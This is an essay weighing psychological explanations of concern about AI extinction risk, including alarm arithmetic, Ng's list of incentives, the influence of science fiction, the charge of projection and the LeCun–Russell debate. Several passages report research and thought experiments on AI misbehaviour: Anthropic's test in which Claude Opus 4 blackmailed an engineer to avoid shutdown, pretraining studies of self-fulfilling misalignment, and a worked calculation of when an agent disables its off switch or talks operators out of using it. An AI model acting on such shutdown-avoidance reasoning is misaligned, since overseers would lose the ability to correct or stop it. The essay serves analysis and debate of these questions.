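A successful debunking argument would leave the probability of danger close to what it was before anyone raised the alarm. Suppose you think a new technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and then the community of people who study it raises the alarm. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 50 would be dangerous and 950 would not. If the community raises the alarm in 80% of the dangerous cases and 60% of the harmless ones, it will give 40 true alarms and 570 false ones. Only 40 of the 610 alarms are true, so hearing one should raise your estimate from 5% to about 6.6%.

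A more careful community might raise the alarm in 80% of the dangerous cases but only 10% of the harmless ones. It would raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30% of its alarms would be true.

| Alarm when the danger is real | Alarm when it is not | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | about 30% |
| 80% | 60% | about 6.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 5% |

If the community is equally likely to raise the alarm whether or not there is danger, the alarm carries no information, and the chance of danger stays at the original 5%. To argue that the alarm lowers that chance, a critic would have to show that the community is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger, which would be strange for any group.

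These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show why critics are right to care about psychology. Someone who thought the community was careful and then learned it was jumpy should lower their estimate from about 30% to 6.6%. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should estimate about 11%.

The critics are also right that a large number of worried people can be misleading. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and an alarm from one member of the jumpy community multiplies those odds by 80/60, or about 1.33. If you treated ten members as independent witnesses, you would multiply the odds by 1.33 ten times and get a probability of 48%. That would be a bad error if all ten had read the same essays and talked to one another, because together they might provide little more evidence than one member. Hinton and Bengio came to the concern by a different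 route, so their concern is stronger evidence than that of two more members of the rationalist community would be.

All of this applies to testimony, which we take on trust, and almost as well to intuitive estimates of probability. When Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at more than 10%, there was no calculation for others to check, and Huang's estimate of 0% has the same weakness. A person who gives such a figure weighs many considerations and reports how likely the outcome seems, and a frightened person may well report a higher number.

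An argument is different when other people can check its steps, because they can judge it without considering why its author believes it. When Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that computing power would soon go to infinity, a critic could easily have explained the argument by his enthusiasm for the Singularity. Hanson instead used population figures to dispute the step from more researchers to faster progress. His objection would have been just as good if Yudkowsky had been indifferent to the subject, and Yudkowsky's enthusiasm alone would not have shown that the argument was wrong.

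Most arguments about AI are less tidy than that one, because they combine steps that anyone can check with premises that are judgements, such as the claim that a machine much more capable than us would get its way. A psychological explanation of those judgements can weaken our trust in them. Psychology can also affect which arguments people find. A worried community will look harder for reasons to worry, and may produce twenty sound considerations on one side and two on the other. The remedy is to look for the missing considerations while keeping the twenty, which are still sound.

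### Ng's list of incentives

Ng's Halloween letter in The Batch is mostly about why people might raise a false alarm. It lists five incentives. People might want to hobble competitors, impress investors or get attention, and legislators or companies might want to pose as saviours. Businesses that help AI developers comply with regulations also gain when there are more regulations. Ng accused a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, of having this kind of conflict of interest.

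In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) offers one way to judge such a list by asking when it is reasonable to discount what someone tells us because they are biased. In an example he takes from another philosopher, you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own, because fathers in general are poor judges of their children's playing. Ballantyne adds that you should think again if the father is a professional contest judge specially trained to avoid favouritism.

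Some of the incentives Ng lists give people a reason to warn of danger whether or not it is real. A company that would profit from strict rules has such a reason, so even someone with no opinion about AI should give its warnings less weight. But this applies only to people who have the incentive. Most of those on the list don't apply to a professor who isn't selling a product, promoting a bill or running a compliance business. The desire for attention applies to nearly everyone, including critics who write newsletters about their opponents' psychology.

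Ballantyne rejects another way of reaching the same conclusion, which he calls dogmatic dismissal. Someone who reasons this way assumes that he is right and his opponent is therefore wrong, then concludes that only bias can explain her mistake because she is clever and well informed. Anyone could use this argument against any opponent, including a real expert. Ng comes close to it when he assumes that the dangers are unrealistic.

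Ng's psychological explanation, that praise draws people into stronger and stronger warnings, is more interesting than the incentives because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. He says some of them keep going because of commitment and consistency bias, the tendency to stick to one's earlier statements. If this bias were the main cause of the concern, we would expect people rarely to reverse a public position. Yet Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, two of the most influential people in the field, both did so when they became concerned. The bias might still explain why neither has gone back. It might equally affect Ng, who had published a letter against the same fears a year earlier.

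The end of the letter is much more cautious than the beginning. Ng says he usually argues about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source software, because motives are so hard to guess. He thinks understanding people's motives helps him sympathise with them and predict their behaviour. He encourages people to be open about their own motives, and says he strongly supports the AI community and open source. If, as he concludes, substance matters most, we can use the five incentives to decide whose word to discount, but whether AI is dangerous is still an open question.

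*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, another letter on the site of Ng's company, accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block open-source rivals.

### Diagnosing the optimists

Optimists have motives too, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the head of a chip company would call AI safe in 95% of cases where it was safe and 90% where it was dangerous. His reassurance should then lower your estimate of the danger from 5% to about 4.7%. Huang's commercial interest makes his confidence nearly worthless as evidence to anyone who can't check his reasons, though it doesn't make him wrong.

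Most executives probably believe what they say. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip describes an imaginary billionaire, Connor, who would gain a great deal if income tax disappeared. Connor sincerely believes that income tax is theft and has sophisticated arguments for this view. Worsnip thinks Connor should still be less confident, because his belief suits him so well that his interests have probably influenced his reasoning, and he couldn't tell by introspection if they had. An AI executive who thinks the risk is negligible is in much the same position, because his belief spares him from having to choose between his company and his grandchildren.

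Worsnip concludes, against Lewis, that it is not fallacious to question people's motives when judging how well supported their beliefs are. Another of Worsnip's imaginary characters is a religious philosopher who holds that the origins of a belief are irrelevant, a view that protects her faith. Lewis closely resembles her, since he was defending his own religion when he invented Bulver. By Worsnip's reasoning, this should have made Lewis somewhat less sure of his view, though it doesn't show that he was wrong.

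Worsnip distinguishes wishful thinking, in which people believe something partly because they want it to be true, from motivated reasoning, in which they believe it partly because they want to believe it. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so wishful thinking should mostly make people optimistic. Motivated reasoning could make people more or less worried, because it is comfortable to believe that your industry is harmless, but it may also be flattering to believe that you are working on the most important problem in history.

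In 2026, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, of a Boston University lab that studies mind and morality, offered psychological explanations for the views of both AI executives and AI's opponents. They suspect that the executives have come to believe their own hype. They also think that writers, artists and academics accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their livelihoods and status. Citing the genetic fallacy, they said that these explanations refuted nothing, and then went through the arguments one at a time. On the environment, for instance, they put a year of heavy chatbot use at about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, against 14 tonnes for the average American's total. Lewis would have wanted them to check the arguments before explaining why people accept them, but they did at least check them. They count human extinction among the worries about AI that deserve to be taken more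 seriously.

In *The rise of AI denialism* (2025), Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, asked why so many people had come to think that AI was stalling, that its output was "slop" and that the boom was a bubble. He answered that society was entering denial, the first stage of grief, because people were frightened of losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Rosenberg called it wishful thinking to treat AI as just another technology boom and warned that denial would make it harder to prepare for the risks.

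Bender, a linguist and co-author of *The AI Con*, replied that calling opponents deniers is a way to dismiss them without listening. She wrote that people like her reject the assumptions that AI's promoters share with the "doomers" and want to talk about harms that companies are doing now, and that they are neither frightened nor uninformed. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens distinguished denialism, which is rejecting established facts, from denial, which is a way of coping with distress. He accused Rosenberg of shifting from one to the other without naming anyone who had done either.

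Rosenberg was right that AI was still improving fast, but we know this from the later record, including the Navier–Stokes result that Alexander cites, rather than from anyone's grief. His diagnosis is also a problem for critics who say that fear makes people believe in overwhelmingly powerful AI, because he says that fear makes people refuse to believe in it. Both could be true of different people. But if fear can lead to either belief, learning that someone is afraid tells us very little about whether they are mistaken.

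Some philosophers think that explaining away a person's sincere reasons can also be morally wrong. Flowerree, in *When to Psychologize?*, argues that we should do it only when we are in a position to know that the other person is in bad faith. Shields (2026) argues that it depends on power, and that we should be more willing to psychologize people in high office. This rule would allow much more speculation about the head of an AI company than about an anxious student who posts on LessWrong. Worsnip's talk *In Defense of Psychologizing* (2026) responds to the moral objections.

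Another reason for caution is that people find bias in others much more easily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Ballantyne explains that we judge other people by their behaviour but ourselves by introspection, which rarely reveals a bias. He cites an experiment in which students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq saw more self-interest in the decision than students who supported it. Ballantyne compares us to a pilot at high altitude whose brain may be short of oxygen. Her calculations will seem fine to her either way, so thinking harder won't help, and she needs an oxygen meter. For bias, arguing with people who have different biases is a rough substitute for the meter. Kumar and colleagues, whose views of AI ranged from cautious optimism to extreme worry, wrote their essay that way.

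## Does the concern rest on science fiction?

The concern's origins in science fiction are easy to document, because many of the people who first warned about thinking machines read, wrote or cited it. In *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published by Techdirt in 2023, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt listed ways to spot an "AI doomer", including "Watched/read too much sci-fi". Other critics have made the charge more carefully.

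Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* in Zagreb in October 2016 and published the text on his site, Idle Words. He begins with the Los Alamos physicists who checked, before the first atomic test, whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. He then calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", but says enough people believe in it that it needs an answer.

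Part of Cegłowski's answer deals with the arguments themselves. Like Pinker, he doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. He points out that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a cat carrier, and that Australian troops with machine guns failed to defeat emus in the 1930s. The cleverest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft, so he suggests that a brilliant machine might not do much either. The strength of these objections doesn't depend on whether the concern came from science fiction. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), written for MIRI, answers them point by point.

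A few of the objections also rely on fiction. Cegłowski argues that intelligence depends on a whole civilisation, and points out that the castaways in the sitcom *Gilligan's Island* had a genius among them and still couldn't build a boat. He also argues that complex minds have complex motives, citing a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that despairs on learning that its purpose is to pass the butter. He is at least mostly joking, but the robot's despair isn't evidence about real minds, because the scriptwriters could just as easily have made it love the task.

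The rest of the talk takes what Cegłowski calls the outside view, which ignores the arguments and looks at the people making them. He gives the example of strangers in funny robes who come to your door and, after an hour, convince you that a UFO is on its way. Even then, he thinks, the robes are a reason for doubt. To him, concern about AI risk looks from the outside like a religion whose believers build their own god, multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities and imagine that they are Batman. His remedy is "better scifi", meaning Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers, who had lived through war and totalitarian rule and knew the limits of utopian thinking.

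One endorsement of the talk, in Boing Boing (2016), came from a science fiction writer who had used the ideas the talk criticizes in a novella, but now called them "fundamentally evidence-free". Boing Boing recommended the talk again in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023) argues that Turing and Good took the idea of a machine takeover from novels and read figurative stories as literal forecasts. She says transhumanists and the AI industry then did the same, citing fiction in place of evidence. She also thinks the fear helps the industry avoid facing the damage it does to society and the environment.

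Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, likewise traces both the hopes and the fears about AI partly to science fiction. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, treats optimists and "doomsters" as two sects of one movement and attributes most of the movement's ideas to postwar science fiction, absorbed through films, television and comic books.

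A critic who says the concern comes from science fiction may mean that novelists supplied the idea, that films make the danger feel likely by making it easy to picture, or that people have copied a plot in which one machine suddenly revolts. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### Where the idea came from

Heffernan's best evidence is *Erewhon*, the Butler novel that Turing listed in a 1950 paper and cited in a 1951 lecture. The Erewhonians become so afraid of evolving machines that they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they choose after arguing for years about whether to spare a kind of mangle used by washerwomen. In a later preface, Butler called the debate an example of a "specious misuse of analogy". Heffernan concludes that Turing, who was known for being overly literal, mistook a satire for a prediction.

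Turing's lecture gives reasons for expecting machines to take control that don't depend on fiction. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon surpass our "feeble powers". He then mentions the novel *Erewhon* to show what sort of takeover he has in mind, but his argument would be the same without it. Good's remark about taking science fiction seriously also came after an argument that didn't depend on it, and Wiener started from a program that played draughts.

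Heffernan also describes AI researchers influencing science fiction. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and another AI researcher, Marvin Minsky, while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Good had published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine three years before the film came out in 1968, so HAL, the film's murderous computer, may have been influenced by Good's argument but can't have inspired it. Heffernan describes the influence as a circle, because HAL then became a "holy grail" for AI researchers.

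According to the blog, an early source may be Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", published in *Playboy* in January 1965. In stories of this type, a sufficiently complex system wakes up by itself with a survival instinct and a wish to dominate. But Good had been describing self-improving machines since 1962, and he had engineers building them on purpose. Instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival instinct either.

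Even if concern about extinction from AI came directly from a novel, that would do little to show the concern is mistaken. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard read it about a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who dismissed Szilard's worries because they resembled the novel would have been wrong, since atomic bombs turned out to be possible.

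### Fictional evidence

*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, quotes a reader who objected that "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. The blogger took the phrase to include Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky had published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* the previous October. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and define the mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story. Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard about was the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

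Yudkowsky's main objection is that a storyteller can't say "I don't know". He imagines one who tries, and whose hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Real storytellers have to choose, and every choice makes the whole story less likely. If a plot has ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky thinks audiences don't feel how unlikely the whole story is because they have a short name for it, such as "The Matrix".

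Yudkowsky argued that people can treat a film's events as evidence even when they know the events are fictional. Nobody who had watched *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war, but people would object to building a very smart AI because this had led to nuclear war in the film. He once caught himself doing much the same. In an argument about brain implants, he indignantly defended the abilities of a character in a Vinge novel by pointing out that the man had lost most of his hardware.

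Yudkowsky warned against mistaking fiction for evidence nine years before Cegłowski's talk. Stories could still have influenced Yudkowsky's sense of what was likely without appearing in his arguments.

It isn't clear whether films would make people more or less worried about extinction from AI. As Bostrom pointed out, films favour heroes who win, and that ought to make extinction feel less likely. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, thought that the association with science fiction had put some academics off the subject.

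To test whether science fiction causes some of the concern, researchers could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or a film of the same length with no robots in it, then ask them some weeks later how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A survey that found more worry among science fiction fans would be much weaker evidence, because people who are already worried may choose those films.

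Neither Cegłowski nor Yudkowsky cites an experiment on film audiences. Yudkowsky relied on priming studies, in which a glimpse of a single word seemed to shift people's estimates of probability, but psychologists have since failed to replicate many of the best-known priming results. Their idea that films make extinction feel likely is a reasonable guess, but they don't estimate the size of the effect. Even if the effect on the general public were large, we could infer little from it about experts such as Hinton and Bengio.

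### How much of the plot is left?

The technical argument for extinction risk depends only on a very capable system with a badly chosen goal. It doesn't require the plot of the standard film, in which a machine becomes conscious, turns against us and starts a war that people narrowly win. In Cegłowski's summary of the paperclip maximiser (an imaginary machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips), the computer first becomes sentient, but that detail comes from the films.

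Grba, who thinks little of the whole field, describes this more accurately. Grba writes that in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, the trouble comes from the simplistic reasoning of systems that optimise for fixed objectives, not from any will to power.

Some scenarios would make poor films. Critch and Krueger list unsafe races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, and human enfeeblement, and they think AI could lead to extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. Writers have by now imagined nearly every future for AI, including enfeeblement in *WALL-E* and a pleasant future in *Star Trek*, so a scenario's resemblance to a story is hardly evidence against it.

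Other scenarios do follow a science fiction plot. Cegłowski quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a machine that bides its time, then releases nerve gas or "mosquito-like missiles" from every square metre of the globe at once. Yudkowsky complained that *The Matrix* makes people think of marching robot armies, but his alternative, a superintelligence "snapping nanotechnological fingers", also sounds like science fiction. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, includes a scheming system called Agent-4.

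In defence of these writers, critics ask for stories. Any answer to Marcus's question about how a hostile machine would kill everyone will be a chain of specific events. Yudkowsky's point about details counts against each such chain. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that at least one of them would work, since Bostrom's missile scenario can be very unlikely even if extinction by one route or another is not.

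Suspicion about the influence of fiction is most useful when the scenario involves one machine striking suddenly. Nobody knows whether progress will be sudden or whether one system will get far ahead of all the others, and people concerned about extinction from AI disagree about both. Someone whose estimate of the danger depends on a secret plan and an overnight attack should ask what supports those parts besides their dramatic appeal.

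### A prize for hopeful films

In March 2026 Diamandis acted on the theory that films make people afraid. He offered $3.5 million for "optimistic sci-fi" through the XPRIZE Foundation, which he founded, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*. Entrants to the Future Vision XPRIZE submit three-minute trailers or short films. Five finalists receive $100,000 each, and the winner gets another $2.5 million to make a full-length film. Google is one of the backers, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*, also supports the project.

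Diamandis and Cegłowski both want better science fiction, but they would probably give the prize to different films. Cegłowski admires writers who are humble about what people can do with technology, so he is unlikely to want a cheerful film that Google helped pay for.

If *The Terminator* is a bad basis for forecasts about AI, so is the winning film about a kind machine, because both are fiction. The film may still cheer people up. The organisers could test whether it changes people's views of AI by showing it to a random half of a large group and asking everyone about AI a month later.

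### When the machines read the stories

Stories could also influence AI systems directly. A language model learns by predicting large amounts of text, some of it about AI systems that lie, scheme and kill. Anthropic describes this first stage of training as teaching a model to simulate characters, including the helpful assistant. If most of the AI characters in the text are villains, the assistant may behave slightly like them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions.

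In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could experiment on it with the technology of the time, but researchers can now experiment on this part of it.

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text with most of the material about AI removed, including hostile fictional machines such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

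They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with one good and one bad option. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. They based the extra documents on only some of the scenarios, to test whether any effect would carry over to the others.

| Training text | Bad option chosen, questions the extra documents covered | Bad option chosen, other questions |
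|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples made a large difference. The bad ones made little, and none on the questions that the researchers had held back. A model that answered at random would choose the bad option half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. All four models then had the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Afterwards, the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the one with ordinary text. The model with good examples still behaved best. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it chose the bad option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model with ordinary text.

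The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and safety research along with stories about HAL. Tice and colleagues separately tested hopeful fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The results were disappointing, and documents that read like short articles worked far better. They suspected that the stories spent too many words on plot and that the articles resembled the test questions. The models were far smaller than the ones people use, and multiple-choice answers are limited evidence of how a model would act.

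In one Anthropic test, a model running a fictional company's email could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed this mainly to gaps in the company's safety training. They think that where the training gave no guidance, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, an earlier Claude model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

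They then had a model write new stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at blackmail. Training on these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training on good stories can improve a model, but this doesn't show that bad stories caused its misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour to about zero with conversations in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas, though nobody thinks that reading bad advice caused the blackmail. The post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* similarly criticises Anthropic for presenting loosely relevant research as evidence that writing about bad AI produces bad AI. Its author still thinks that some misbehaviour is probably role-play from the training text. A direct test would be to remove only science fiction from the training text and see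 whether the blackmail stops.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, it is awkward for both sides. The stories would be a cause of danger as well as of fear, because blackmail by a model is real even if the model learned it from stories about HAL. People concerned about AI have also been writing material of this kind. The same post quotes Anthropic as saying that assistants early in training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make more paperclips. That idea is more likely to have come from essays on AI risk than from Hollywood.

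Misbehaviour that a model copies from a character is also weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than misbehaviour that it reasons its way to, and it may be easier to train away. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test. But a model can do well on one test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios much like the test, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios.

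## Does the argument give machines human drives?

Many critics think that people who fear AI attribute their own drives to it, which psychologists call projection. If only creatures like us care about surviving and getting their way, a very capable machine would have no reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, and the argument for extinction risk would be missing a central step.

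### Alpha males and elephants

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Human intelligence came from natural selection, which is competitive, so our ability to reason comes with a desire to dominate rivals. Someone who has only met such minds may think the desire is part of the ability. Pinker made the same argument in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), comparing the worry to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. An engineered machine could just as easily think like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

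In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence doesn't generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. They concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argued that AI systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

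Elephants show that a clever animal needn't want to dominate others, but such an animal can still cause harm. A hungry herd, for example, can damage a farmer's maize.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes the same charge in a few lines titled *Lemoine Syndrome*, presumably after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Harnad thinks that people who expect AI to "want" to avoid being unplugged are projecting their own evolved tendencies, and that people "en-Nobelled" for their work on AI are as prone to this as anyone. He writes that AI feels nothing and just follows its users' orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok". But Wiener's warning in 1960 was about an algorithm that runs amok while following orders.

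The psychologist Iris Berent proposed another mechanism in *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). She argues that we instinctively divide the world into objects, which move when something pushes them, and agents, which have minds. A thinking machine fits neither group, so we imagine it has a mind of its own. It also unsettles us, and we mistake our unease for a threat from the machine. This might explain why stories of rebellious artefacts are much older than computers. Berent cites psychological testing as evidence for the instinctive division, but not for the claim that it leads to fear of a takeover. She grants that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible.

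Researchers could test the projection theory with existing psychological questionnaires that measure a taste for dominance. If the theory is right, people who enjoy dominating others should expect machines to enjoy it too, and should worry more about extinction from AI than equally well-informed people who don't enjoy it.

### The machine as a capitalist

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that when technologists imagine superintelligence, they project the behaviour of their own companies rather than human nature in general, and so create "a devil in their own image". *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies pursue their goals just as single-mindedly. They try to grow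 exponentially and crush their competitors, and one of them had the motto "Move fast and break things". He argues that the imagined AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's present course is a good idea, and that corporations lack it too because the market doesn't reward it.

Chiang thinks the fear is probably genuine. He reasons that if the warnings were a ploy to distract people from what Facebook does with their data, Mark Zuckerberg would be giving the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg is fairly complacent about AI. That complacency is also a problem for Chiang's own theory that ruthless founders see themselves in the machine. The motto was Facebook's, so if the theory were right, Zuckerberg should be especially frightened.

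The critic Katherine Cross, whom Boing Boing quoted approvingly in 2018, likewise thought that technology barons fear an AI that is "too much like them".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018) that he hesitates to diagnose projection even in patients unless he knows them very well. He has seen amateurs decide that a woman who says her husband hates their children must unconsciously hate them herself, and then be shocked to learn that the husband was abusing them. Such explanations are also easy to invent. Alexander makes one up for black holes, in which Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because star physicists suck up all the money in their universities.

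Alexander also points out that the idea didn't come from Silicon Valley tycoons, who took it up after Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed it. The idea is older than their work, since Wiener published his warning when Bill Gates, one of the billionaires Chiang names, was four.

komponisto, a commenter under Alexander's post, pointed out that saying AI would be dangerous in the way corporations are is only reassuring to someone who thinks corporations are harmless, and Chiang thinks the opposite. A corporation has no testosterone, but it still tends to seek market share and political influence because these help it make money. The comparison is imperfect, since corporations consist of people who do have evolved drives, but it supports the worry at least as much as it undermines it.

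### Fetching the coffee

The standard reply to the projection charge is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses learns to protect its queen because a queen is useful in nearly every plan for winning. It has no fondness for the queen and will sacrifice it if that forces checkmate. Similarly, staying switched on and keeping its present goal would help an agent with nearly any task, and money and computing power would help with most. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called the tendencies to seek such means "basic AI drives" in a 2008 paper, a name that probably didn't reassure critics who suspect projection.

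The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known example in a Facebook debate with LeCun, Zador and Bengio about the Scientific American article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. In Russell's toy problem, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk of being switched off, the robot's best solution includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that this takes "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

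An agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off without feeling fear. Suppose it scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish but loses 0.02 for the time and effort, so it scores 0.98. An agent that chooses the higher score will disable the switch. Even the fictional shmoo, which wants only to be eaten, has to stay alive until someone is ready to eat it.

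Now suppose the designers subtract 0.10 from the score for disabling the switch. Disabling it then scores only 0.88, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

The agent will disable the switch whenever the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task is greater than the cost plus the penalty. With a cost of 0.02, a penalty of 0.10 and a task worth 1, it will disable the switch if the chance of a shutdown is above 12%.

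| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of shutdown, no penalty | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10% chance of shutdown, penalty of 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20% chance of shutdown, penalty of 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 10% chance of shutdown, penalty of 0.10, task worth 10 | 9.00 | 9.88 |

The penalty that works in the second row fails if the operators become more likely to use the switch, or if the task becomes more valuable. A much larger penalty would fix both problems, but it would still cover only the actions the designers thought of. If talking the operator out of using the switch takes 0.05 off the agent's score, and nobody has set an added penalty for persuasion, the agent scores 0.95 without touching the switch.

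Russell's argument proves that an agent can have a reason to protect itself without having a survival instinct. Whether an agent will protect itself also depends on what else counts towards its score, and real AI systems may not choose their actions by maximising a score at all.

### LeCun's brakes

LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

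Another of his answers was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself and you can turn it off. This is true of coffee, but less so of the example that began the argument, a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, because that task never ends.

LeCun also wanted a way to add new terms to a machine's objective when it behaved badly. People would certainly need one, but an agent that judges everything by its present objective loses from a change to that objective much as it loses from a shutdown, so it has a similar reason to resist. The designers would have to make the agent willing to accept the change and ensure that it stayed willing.

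LeCun proposed that, if all else failed, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He expected the second machine to win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell called this kind of solution "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the second machine might also have the wrong values, and would have weapons. LeCun said he meant something more like a police force with jurisdiction only over AI.

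Zador questioned whether killing the human would be the robot's best way to avoid being switched off. Killing people is risky because others would retaliate. He compared choosing to kill to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. He suggested that humans think of killing first because it is one of our own habits. A robot powerful enough to get away with killing could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch.

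Zador may well be right that the idea of a murderous robot comes partly from human imagination. But his forcefield example concedes the rest of Russell's argument, because the robot still makes sure that nobody can turn it off. Russell replied that he was trying to avoid this too.

They then argued about Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun mentioned that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only the extremely stupid would do. LeCun thought this was normal, because nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people correct it when bad effects appear, as they do with laws.

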